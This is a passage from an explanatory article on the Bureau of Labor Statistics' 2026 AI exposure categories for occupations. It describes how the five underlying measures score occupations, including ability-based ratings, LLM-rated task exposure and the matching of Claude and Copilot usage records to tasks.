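# The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' AI Exposure Categories for Occupations

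## What the Bureau published and the terms it uses

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a table that places each of 831 occupations in one of four categories of exposure to artificial intelligence (AI): low, moderate, high or very high. AI exposure here means the degree to which AI could assist with or do an occupation's work, or to which records of AI use show it doing such work. It does not mean job loss. The table supplements the Bureau's employment projections for 2025 to 2035, published the same day. On the accompanying page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the Bureau calls the effects of AI on employment "highly uncertain" and offers the categories as extra information for people planning their careers.

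The Bureau took five existing measures of AI exposure from university and company researchers, ranked the occupations on each, and combined the ranks. Three of the measures are based on judgments about what AI could do in an occupation, and two are based on records of what people use AI for.

### The Bureau and its projections

BLS is an agency of the US Department of Labor, founded in 1884. On its *About Us* page, it describes itself as the government's "principal fact-finding agency" for labor economics and statistics. Most of its figures, such as those in the monthly jobs report, describe the present or the recent past. But each year, staff in its projections program estimate employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations across about 300 industries.

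The Bureau projects employment in six linked steps, which it describes in its *Employment Projections Methods Overview*. Staff first use Census Bureau population projections to estimate how many people will be working or looking for work. They then use a model of the whole economy to estimate total output, and divide that output into demand for particular goods and services. They use that demand to calculate how much each industry will have to produce, and then how many workers it will need to produce it. In the last step, they split each industry's workers among occupations. To do this, BLS economists read research and news stories, interview experts, and judge whether an occupation's share of its industry's jobs is likely to change. An economist who expects AI to reduce the need for some kind of clerk can lower that occupation's share.

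BLS calls the result a projection rather than a forecast, meaning a scenario that depends on certain assumptions. Two of these are that the economy will be at about full employment in the final year and that technology will advance at about its past pace. The Bureau acknowledges in its news release, *Employment Projections* (2026), that AI puts the second assumption in doubt. It writes that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than before. It could assume faster productivity growth in some industries than in others, but it has no data on which to base the differences. It therefore assumes the historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence.

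The 2035 figure for an occupation may include little or no allowance for AI. The exposure table adds some of the missing context but does not correct the figure.

The table's likely readers are the people who already use the projections. According to BLS, they include students and their parents and teachers, jobseekers, career counselors, researchers, other federal agencies, and the state workforce agencies that prepare local projections from the national ones. Policymakers use both the national and local projections to decide which training programs to fund. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which plans to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures of this kind, responded to the new categories with a public statement describing them as a tool for seeing where tasks "and possibly employment" may change. The Bureau itself does not claim that the table shows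 where employment may change.

### Occupations, tasks and activities

In federal statistics, a job is the set of activities that one person performs for one employer, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the federal list of occupations. In *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the Bureau gives the example of a worker with the title "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", whose occupation in the SOC is registered nurse. The current version, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code, and the first two digits identify its major group. The code for customer service representatives is 43-4051, which places them among office and administrative support occupations. The projections program uses a list based on the SOC, with 831 detailed occupations, and the exposure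 table follows that list.

Each exposure category applies to an occupation, not to an individual job. Two people with the same occupation code therefore get the same rating, even if they do quite different work.

An SOC definition runs to a few sentences, too little to judge what AI could do in an occupation. For a fuller description, all five measures rely on O\*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It describes about 1,000 occupations in several ways, three of which matter here:

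- **Tasks** are pieces of work specific to one occupation. There are about 19,000.
- **Work activities** are more general descriptions that many occupations share. O\*NET arranges them in three levels, which Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, count as roughly 2,000 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 generalized activities.
- **Abilities** are, in the words of O\*NET's *Content Model Reference*, the "natural talents and capabilities" that affect how well a person can work. Oral comprehension is one.

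It matters whether a researcher scores activities or tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *GPTs are GPTs* with the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions". O\*NET assigns it both to gambling cage workers, who cash checks for patrons in person, and to online merchants, who e-mail a confirmation when a sale goes through. Software that suits the merchant may be of no use to the cage worker, so a researcher who scores activities has to distinguish the two cases. Scoring tasks avoids that problem but requires judging many thousands of separate statements.

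### What it means to call an occupation exposed

For example, O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. These include keeping records of inquiries and complaints, reviewing insurance policies to determine whether a loss is covered, working out charges, completing contract forms, and resolving complaints by exchanging merchandise, refunding money or adjusting bills.

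A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that produces and interprets language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. An LLM can write the record of a call from its transcript, or read an insurance policy and draft an answer about coverage. To adjust a bill, it needs other software that connects it to the company's accounts. It cannot physically take a returned product from a customer. An analyst assesses *theoretical exposure* by asking, for each task on the list, whether AI could do it or speed it up. An analyst can also start from the abilities the work requires, here oral comprehension and written expression, and ask how closely AI's capabilities relate to them.

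*Observed exposure* is based on records of AI use. Researchers take chatbot conversations, or requests that other software sends to an LLM, and match them to O\*NET's tasks or activities. If many of these conversations or requests resemble the work of a customer service representative, that occupation's observed exposure goes up.

The tasks an LLM could speed up in theory can differ from those people are observed using it for. Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as one that an LLM could speed up without further software. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found no sign of the task in Claude's usage records. They still thought the rating was right, and that legal constraints or the need for special software or human review can keep people from using an LLM for a task it could speed up.

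The records have their own weakness because they do not reveal the user's occupation. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) point out in an earlier Anthropic study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want advice on their own diet. Likewise, a shop owner who asks a chatbot to draft a reply to an unhappy customer is doing work much like customer service, but has a different occupation code. Observed exposure is evidence that people use AI for a kind of work, but it does not establish that workers in the occupation do.

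*Automation* means that AI does a task in a worker's place, as when an LLM takes a call and files the record with no representative on the line. *Augmentation* means that AI helps a worker do the task, as when an LLM drafts the record and the representative corrects it. The difference matters a great deal to the representative, but exposure covers both. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without specifying which of the two will happen. Anthropic's researchers give automated use more weight in their own measure, but the Bureau's final categories do not separate it from augmentation.

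The Bureau rates customer service representatives and web developers as having very high exposure. TechInformed, a technology news site, counts 206 occupations in that category, about a quarter of the table.

### The four categories and their limits

The Bureau gives written descriptions only for the low and very high categories. For an occupation with low exposure, the requirements generally "do not match well with the current capabilities of AI models", and LLMs "have not been observed performing many of the occupation's tasks". Very high exposure generally means that AI can complete or assist with "a larger fraction" of the tasks than in other occupations, and that LLMs "have been observed performing some of the occupation's tasks". The moderate and high categories fall between these two.

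These descriptions are too loose to sort occupations by. An occupation in which LLMs have performed some tasks, but not many, fits what the Bureau writes about observed use at both ends of the scale. The Bureau calculated the categories from each occupation's ranks, and the descriptions explain the results in words. The word "current" can also mislead, because the three theoretical measures assume AI as it stood no later than the middle of 2023.

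BLS says that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, nor an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers AI will replace. It also warns that employment will not necessarily decline in an occupation with high or very high exposure, and that an occupation with low exposure is not necessarily safe from AI or later technology.

These exclusions follow from what the five measures leave out. Predicting adoption from exposure would require knowing what the AI costs, what the law allows, and how much checking the output needs. Predicting employment from adoption would require knowing whether AI does the work in place of people, and whether customers buy more of a service once it becomes cheaper to provide. None of the five scores uses prices or wages. Customer service representatives and web developers are in the same category, yet the Bureau projects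 that employment will fall for the representatives and grow for the developers.

The labels are therefore less useful to a career planner than they seem. A "very high" label is a good reason to find out which of an occupation's tasks AI tools can take on and whether people in the field already use them. It does not indicate whether there will be work, which is probably what the reader wanted to know.

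The categories are also relative. For each of the five measures, the Bureau replaced an occupation's score with its percentile rank, the share of occupations that score strictly lower. The ranks show the order of the scores but not their size. If there were only three occupations, and the share of their tasks that AI could do rose from 5, 3 and 1 percent to 90, 60 and 30 percent, all three would be far more exposed but their ranks would not change.

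"Very high" means that an occupation is more exposed than most others, whether AI could do almost nothing or almost everything. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, human raters judged that an LLM alone could at least halve the time needed for 14 percent of tasks in the average occupation. The figure was 46 percent when they also counted tasks that would need extra software built around the LLM. Either set of scores puts some occupations at the top, so ranks alone don't show this large difference in exposure.

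Comparisons over time have the same problem. If the Bureau repeats the exercise in a later year, an occupation could drop from high to moderate even though AI does more of its work than before, because exposure rose more in other occupations. An occupation could also stay in the low category while AI takes on more of its tasks, if other occupations remain more exposed.

### The five sources

Three of the Bureau's sources measure theoretical exposure. The oldest is *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The others are *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, and *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang. For observed exposure, the Bureau used *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, and *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft.

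| Authors | Exposure | What they measure | Who or what did the rating | Year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Theoretical | Whether AI capabilities relate to the abilities an occupation requires | People, through an online survey | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Theoretical | Whether an LLM could cut the time that tasks take | People familiar with LLMs; GPT-4 | 2023 |
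| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Theoretical | Whether an LLM could cut the time that tasks take | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory (Anthropic) | Observed | Use of Claude, matched to tasks | Claude | 2025 for usage; 2023 for occupations and theoretical task ratings |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Observed | Use of Copilot, matched to work activities | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | 2024; 2025 for sorting physical from nonphysical tasks |

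LLMs did some or all of the rating in four of the five measures. These include both observed measures, for which an LLM matched real conversations to tasks or activities. BLS cautions that such ratings depend on the model and the wording of its instructions. Only Felten, Raj and Seamans relied on people alone, and their data date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release.

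## Three scores of what AI could do in each occupation

The three measures of theoretical exposure come from academic papers, and none of the researchers designed their scores for career guidance. One team wanted a dataset for management scholars, another wanted to know how widely LLMs might affect the economy, and the third was studying share prices. Researchers outside the Bureau also still use the scores. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) uses the oldest to identify the most and least exposed occupations. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) builds company-level measures from the task ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*.

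### Matching AI to abilities

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) starts with ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition, and recognizing instrumental music tracks. These are the applications in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit that kept statistics on AI, had recorded progress since 2010.

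They then surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, about how each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET. From the answers, they gave each of the 520 application-ability pairs a relatedness score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten scores.

To get from abilities to occupations, the researchers used two O\*NET ratings: the importance of an ability in an occupation (I, on a scale up to 5) and its level (L, on a scale up to 7). They divided each rating by its maximum so that both count equally, multiplied the two to get a weight, and took a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

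occupation's score = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with A = 6 and static strength with A = 2. An office job needs some comprehension (L × I = 0.4) and little strength (L × I = 0.1). Its score is (6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 2.6 ÷ 0.5 = 5.2. A second job needs the same comprehension but more strength (L × I = 0.4 for each). Its score is (6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 + 0.4) = 3.2 ÷ 0.8 = 4.0. The second job has the larger weighted sum, 3.2 against 2.6, because it needs more ability overall, and dividing by the total weight removes that advantage.

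The division greatly changes the ranking of some occupations. Surgeons fell from third to 387th, and physicists from fourth to 61st. Physicists rely on a small set of mostly cognitive abilities, while surgeons also need physical, psychomotor and sensory ones, which lower their average. Finally, the researchers averaged the results into 774 SOC occupations and rescaled them to a mean of zero, so a negative score means only that an occupation is below average.

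Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest, while dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers scored lowest. Felten and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing surgeons with slaughterers. Both need steady hands and finger dexterity, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd because surgeons need more reasoning and problem solving. Sensory abilities also matter. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the abilities used by both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th. Most of the accountants' remaining abilities are sensory, such as vision and speech perception, and survey respondents linked these to AI more closely than physical abilities.

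The formula can be criticized for giving chess the same weight as language modeling. The researchers respond that any other weights would have been arbitrary, and that the scores change little when they use a different set of applications. They also found that respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, gave similar answers. Occupations with higher scores, they found, had more job postings asking for AI skills.

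The score changes little with the choice of applications because all of them relate most closely to cognitive and sensory abilities. It therefore largely measures how much of a job is thinking and perceiving rather than lifting and moving. The formula also has no term for how well AI performs, so if a translation program starts making half as many mistakes, its relatedness to oral comprehension stays the same.

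### Asking whether AI could halve the time

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a more practical question. Could a worker of average expertise who had access to an LLM finish a given task in half the time or less, without lowering the quality? They count quality as equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task gets one of three main labels:

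- **E0, no exposure:** an LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** an LLM on its own, through an interface such as ChatGPT, would at least halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** an LLM on its own would not halve the time, but software built around it could.

A fourth label, E3, covers tasks that would also require the LLM to handle images. The researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

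Raters were to assume that the LLM knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied the information, and that it could take in only about 2,000 words of context. Summarizing a medium-length document is therefore E1, and summarizing a longer one is E2. The published examples of E2 software include a tool that suggests replies for customer service agents to use in live conversations. Prescribing allergy medication is also E2, because an LLM could propose a diagnosis and write the prescription, but a person would still have to make the decision. Cleaning or repairing factory equipment is E0.

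The researchers call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A cutoff like this can give an occupation a lower score than another where an LLM would save less time. For example, if an LLM cuts the time for every task in one occupation by 40 percent, it saves 40 percent of the working day, but none of the tasks count as exposed. In another occupation, where all tasks take equally long, it might halve the time for half the tasks and not speed up the rest. That saves only 25 percent of the day, but half the tasks count as exposed.

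The researchers calculated three scores for each occupation from its task labels. E1 alone is the lower bound, and E1 + E2 is the upper bound. The middle score, E1 + 0.5·E2, gives half weight to tasks that need added software, because somebody has to invest in that software first. The table below shows the three scores for an invented occupation, a clinic office assistant with ten equally weighted tasks.

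| Tasks | Label | E1 | E1 + 0.5·E2 | E1 + E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters; translate notices; summarize short meeting records | E1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Search the clinic's files; summarize long insurance policies; look up current fees online | E2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Read text from scanned forms | E3, counted as E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Show visitors to their rooms; clean the waiting room; repair the printer | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
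| **Score (total ÷ 10)** | | **0.30** | **0.50** | **0.70** |

The choice of version can also change the order of occupations. If a second occupation had four E1 tasks and six E0 tasks, it would score 0.40 on all three versions. It would rank above the office assistant on the first version and below it on the other two. The order matters more to the Bureau than the size of the scores because the Bureau works with ranks. It merges all three versions, from both human and LLM raters, into one rank.

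In most of their occupation-level results, Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as core rather than supplemental. If the office assistant's three E0 tasks were supplemental and the other seven were core, the middle score would rise from 0.50 to 0.59.

The paper's best-known results use the middle version. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but the figure was as high as 49 percent once the researchers counted other software and image tools. Exposure tended to rise with wages and was higher for jobs that require a bachelor's degree than for jobs that require no degree. In 34 occupations, including stonemasons, dishwashers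 and motorcycle mechanics, no rater marked any task as exposed.

### How well people and GPT-4 agreed

For the human ratings, the researchers labeled activities that clearly required physical work. Contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labeled the rest. They mostly labeled O\*NET's detailed work activities, plus a subset of tasks, and usually did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. The human ratings therefore have the problem of the cage worker and the online merchant, who do the same activity in different ways. GPT-4 had better information about occupations, because it was given their names with all 19,265 tasks it rated.

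The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones, and compared the labels GPT-4 gave under two slightly different wordings of the rubric. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Version | GPT-4 and people: agreement | GPT-4 and people: correlation | GPT-4, two wordings: agreement | GPT-4, two wordings: correlation |
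|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 81% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.61 |
| E1 + 0.5·E2 | 66% | 0.59 | 76% | 0.71 |
| E1 + E2 | 82% | 0.65 | 82% | 0.68 |

The 81 percent agreement on E1 is not much better than chance. People gave that label to 15 percent of tasks and GPT-4 to 14 percent. Two raters who assigned it at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had labeled E1. The figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labeled E1. The 82 percent agreement on E1 + E2 is a solid result, because chance would produce agreement of only about 50 percent. GPT-4 and people mostly agreed on whether an LLM could help at all with the right software, but they often disagreed on whether a chatbot would be enough.

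Even the better result may somewhat overstate how well GPT-4's ratings agree with the human ones. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's version of the rubric to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent. They acknowledge this and say that neither set should be treated as the truth for judging the other. They also acknowledge that their human raters knew LLMs but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would require people who do the work or know it well.

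Raters tended to disagree about tasks such as negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before an LLM could help. They also tended to disagree about tasks such as counseling, where rules or norms call for human judgment, and tasks such as making reservations, which existing software already handles. Time savings in these cases depend on institutions or on the alternatives to an LLM, and a one-sentence task description gives a rater little information about either.

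Averaging the tasks within an occupation cancels some of the errors, and the researchers report that GPT-4's and the human raters' occupation scores agree closely on the middle version. The highest scores still differ, however. GPT-4 rated every mathematician task as E1. The human raters' highest share of E1 tasks was 76.5 percent, for interpreters and translators, and mathematicians were not in their top five. On E1 + E2, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, compared with 15 for the human raters.

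Wording also affected the scores. Across the 750 occupations that the researchers could match with earlier measures, the median score on the middle version was 0.34 with the main wording given to GPT-4 and 0.24 with the alternative, although the model and the list of tasks were the same.

### The same test with another model

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) scored occupations to find out whether investors had favored companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. They used job titles from online profiles to average the scores over each company's workforce, which gave an exposure score for each of 2,518 publicly traded US companies. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than those in the least exposed fifth.

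This result gives the occupation scores some support, since random scores would be unlikely to separate companies in that way. But it tests averages over whole workforces, so the scores for many individual occupations could be wrong without changing the result much.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4, to rate tasks with the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. On March 29, 2023, they submitted each of the 19,265 tasks with its occupation's title and two worked examples. The model returned a label, a short explanation and its stated confidence. A task counts as 1 if it is directly exposed, 0.5 if it is exposed only with added software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, with no extra weight for core tasks. The researchers also treat tasks that need image tools as unexposed, so the invented office assistant would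 score 0.45 instead of 0.50.

The prompt was more detailed than the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published, and in places stricter. It ruled out any task that requires walking or the use of a hand, and made E0 the default in doubtful cases. It also ruled out decisions that affect people's livelihoods, giving hiring and grading as examples, but the published rubric lists software that assigns letter grades to student essays as an example of E2. A teacher's grading could therefore count as exposed under the rubric but not under the prompt, although both were meant to apply the same test.

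GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 14 percent of tasks as directly exposed, the same share as GPT-4. It rated another 22 percent as exposed with added software, compared with about 42 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure includes image tasks, but these explain little of the gap, because GPT-3.5 Turbo put only 0.6 percent of tasks in the image category. The model and the prompt both changed, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The average occupation scored 0.23, and 17 percent of occupations scored zero. White-collar occupations averaged 0.40, and blue-collar and service occupations averaged 0.09.

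Eisfeldt and colleagues defend using an LLM as a rater. They argue that the model does not need information about its own abilities, because the prompt lists what LLMs can do. The model sorts task descriptions into given categories, as a research assistant would, and they argue that its training text covers more occupations than any assistant they could hire would know about. The model finished the work in less than two days, and they estimate that a person would have needed at least 200 hours.

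They also tested the ratings, using 100 tasks for each test. When they repeated the rating three times with the examples in random order, any two runs matched on at least 88 percent of tasks. Two research assistants and one of the paper's authors then labeled a sample by hand. Each person's labels for whether a task was exposed at all matched the model's on 72 to 86 percent of tasks, and the other people's on 73 to 83 percent. Their labels for direct exposure matched the model's on 78 to 81 percent.

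The repeated runs show that the procedure gives stable answers, but they don't show whether those answers are right. The comparison with people supports the modest claim that the model rated about as well as the assistants the researchers could have hired. But the figures for direct exposure have the same weakness as those for GPT-4. If the human labelers used that label about as often as the model did, they would agree with it roughly 76 percent of the time by chance alone.

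More recent studies suggest that the choice of model affects the level of exposure more than the order of occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a different measure, based on which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Three LLMs each scored nearly 18,000 tasks in 894 occupations. The level of exposure depended on the model, but the rankings of occupations agreed strongly. Individual occupations could still receive quite different scores from different models.

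*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested how prompt wording affects ratings by LLMs. The models rated 2,780 items for qualities such as originality and rigor, each with 58 different prompts. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt, and averaging over many prompts improved the results. The study was not about jobs, and it is uncertain how far its findings apply to O\*NET tasks.

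These findings are fairly reassuring about the Bureau's method, because percentile ranks discard the level of the scores, which varies most from one model to another. A single occupation's rank is less certain, since two rankings of several hundred occupations can agree closely overall even when a few dozen occupations rank very differently.

### Where the three measures part ways

The measures agree most on the least exposed occupations. Seven of the 20 occupations that Felten and colleagues scored lowest are also among the 34 in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed task. These seven include slaughterers, roofers' helpers, and cement masons. AI that works with text and images offers little help with tasks such as pouring concrete, whether a researcher starts from the abilities a job requires or the tasks it involves.

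The scores differ clearly in which occupations they rank highest. Interpreters and translators have the highest share of directly exposed tasks in the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The first version of *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) also lists them among the most exposed occupations. They are missing from the top 20 in Felten and colleagues, even though translation is one of the ten applications. Under the ability method, translation AI adds to translators' score only through the abilities that respondents associated with translation. Many other occupations share those abilities, and translation is only one of the ten terms in each sum.

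Judges, by contrast, rank sixth in Felten and colleagues because their work requires a great deal of comprehension and reasoning. But deciding a case affects people's lives and legally requires a person, so the prompt that Eisfeldt and colleagues used would put that task in E0. Other tasks, such as summarizing filings, could still count as exposed. The two scores can differ because the first is based on the abilities a job needs, while the second is based on whether a tool would save time on particular tasks.

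Mathematicians score near the top with almost every method. Eisfeldt and colleagues conceded in 2023 that this might seem out of place, and cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said that April that GPT-4 saved him tedious work on side tasks but did not directly help him attack unsolved problems. Both his remark and the scores describe the AI of early 2023. An occupation could score high because AI could help with its routine parts, even if AI could not yet do the central part.

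Eloundou and colleagues found little relationship between their ratings and an earlier score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. They suggest that scoring occupations through abilities may give a different picture. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it first appears. They used the 2018 version of that score, which tracked AI progress from 2010 to 2015 and lacked the division that moved surgeons from 3rd place to 387th. They also tested it in a regression alongside several other measures, including one for routine manual work. Such a regression shows what a score adds once the others are known, so two measures that largely agree can look unrelated.

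The Bureau acknowledges that the three sources do not all measure equivalent concepts. Converting their scores to percentile ranks puts them on a common scale but does not change what each one measures. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, also puts the Felten and Eloundou scores on a common scale, but it analyzes them separately and notes that rescaling does not make them equivalent in the technology they cover.

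The three measures are also not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues took their test, labels and half weight for added software from Eloundou and colleagues. If that rubric has a flaw, both sets of scores probably share it, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The ability scores are older and cruder, but they come from people and use a different method, so they provide a more independent check.

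### Treating a job as a set of separate parts

All three measures break an occupation into parts, score each part separately, and average the scores. BLS warns that this leaves out bottlenecks, where one part of the work holds up the others, and complementarities, where one part makes the others more valuable.

When a customer service representative handles a disputed bill, an LLM might read the policy and draft the reply in a minute, and both tasks would count as exposed. But if a manager still takes two days to approve the refund, the customer waits nearly as long as before. The representative saves some time, but the company may be unable to handle many more disputes until it changes how it approves refunds. Raters who look at each task alone can also underestimate the savings, because software that reads the policy, calculates the refund and records the result in one pass may remove the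 work of handing the case from one step to the next.

Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, since some tasks depend on others and some skills may never appear on a task list. If the breakdown does not reflect how people work, they write, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". They offer no correction for this. Felten and colleagues similarly assume that each AI application affects an ability independently of the others. They call this a limitation and say that modeling all possible interactions would be infeasible.

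Averaging scores across abilities creates a similar problem. A surgeon needs sound reasoning and steady hands in the same operation. Averaging a high score for one and a low score for the other puts surgeons near the middle of the ranking. Readers can't tell from that position whether AI helps moderately with everything a surgeon does or helps a lot with planning an operation and not at all with performing it.

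Weights solve only part of this problem. Eloundou and colleagues found that barbers had fairly high exposure, and they attribute such odd results to not weighting tasks by importance. When they used O\*NET's importance ratings, their overall findings barely changed. That supports their broad results, but not the score for barbers or any other single occupation. None of the three measures weights tasks by the hours they take, so in the scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues, a task done once a month counts as much as one that fills every morning.

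Eisfeldt and colleagues also separate exposure in core tasks from exposure in supplemental ones. They reason that AI is more likely to replace workers if it can do their core tasks, and more likely to help them if it does the supplemental ones. This distinction is sensible, but it reflects only how central each task is, not how tasks depend on one another. The Bureau uses their overall score, which does not separate the two kinds of task.

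*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, adds that three limits of those ratings make one another worse: they assume an early 2023 LLM, use an American list of occupations, and rate each task separately. The American list is not a drawback for a US agency, but the other two limits do compound. Rating tasks separately was a reasonable approximation when chatbots answered one request at a time. It becomes less accurate as AI systems carry work from one task to the next.

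## What people use AI for: chatbot records and worker surveys

The other two measures in the Bureau's table are based on records of what people do with Claude and Copilot. These records replace some of the guesswork in the theoretical measures with evidence, but they do not identify the users' occupations. Economists have since asked workers whether they use AI. For some occupations, including customer service representatives, their answers are hard to reconcile with the records.

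### Matching a Claude conversation to a task

Anthropic's score builds on a method that Handa and colleagues developed with a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, held in December 2024 and January 2025. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has Claude sort private conversations and report only totals. Because O\*NET lists so many tasks, they arranged them in a tree, from broad groups down to single tasks. For each conversation, Claude picked a broad group, then a narrower group inside it, and continued until it reached one task. The results were similar when a conversation could match several tasks.

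A match is weak evidence of how difficult the work was. Handa and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to make a basic omelette, which doesn't indicate culinary expertise. They also left out any task that appeared in fewer than 15 conversations or came from fewer than five accounts, mainly to protect users' privacy. The results may therefore omit uncommon tasks that some people use Claude for.

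Claude also sorted the conversations into five patterns of use. In the two classed as automation, the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. In the three classed as augmentation, the user refines a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check finished work. Automation made up 43 percent of conversations and augmentation 57 percent. The true share of augmentation may be higher, because the records don't show whether a user who asked for a finished letter sent it unread or rewrote half of it in a word processor.

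### How Anthropic scores an occupation

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, applied this kind of matching to usage from August and November 2025. They added traffic from Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which a company's software can send requests to Claude without anyone opening a chat window. Their calculation has five parts:

1. They count how often each task appears in work-related use. If several tasks have nearly the same meaning, they divide the count among them.
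2. They exclude any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as one an LLM could not speed up enough, even with added software.
3. They treat a remaining task as covered if its use reaches a minimum level.
4. They give a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentation.
5. They average the results over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

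Suppose a clerk spends 50 percent of the day on a task that companies have automated with Claude, 30 percent on a task that people do with Claude's help, and 20 percent on a task with no recorded use. The clerk's occupation scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65, or 65 percent.

A task counts as covered once its use reaches the minimum, whether one clerk in a hundred uses Claude for it or all of them do. Coverage of 65 percent would therefore not mean that AI does 65 percent of clerks' work.

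Computer programmers have the highest score, at 74.5 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1 percent and data entry keyers at 67.1 percent, according to figures that The Decoder, a technology news site, took from Anthropic's chart. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, so the score cannot rank those occupations against one another. Coverage was only 33 percent in computer and mathematical occupations as a group, compared with 94 percent on the theoretical ratings.

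The second step makes this measure depend on the theoretical ones. If an LLM could not speed up a task in early 2023 but can now, the task adds nothing to the score, however many people use Claude for it. So far this has probably excluded little usage, since tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as not exposed accounted for only 3 percent of Claude usage in Anthropic's earlier reports. It will exclude more as AI improves, unless someone updates the ratings, which Massenkoff and McCrory suggest doing.

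Other steps involve choices with no obvious right answer, such as the minimum level of use and the half weight for augmentation. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this and report that the order of occupations, which is all the Bureau uses, hardly changes under many alternative choices.

Massenkoff and McCrory present their score as a measure of "AI displacement risk", which is why they give automation more weight. But BLS uses the same score in its exposure categories, which it says do not estimate how many workers AI will replace.

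The score also doesn't account for whether Claude did the work well. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report added a measure that weights tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance in the job. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and under the new measure some occupations looked more exposed and others less. Data entry keyers still looked exposed, since Claude was proficient in large parts of their job.

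### How Microsoft scores an occupation

Tomlinson and colleagues do take success into account. They used about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot for the general public, from January to September 2024. A second sample of 100,000 contained only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

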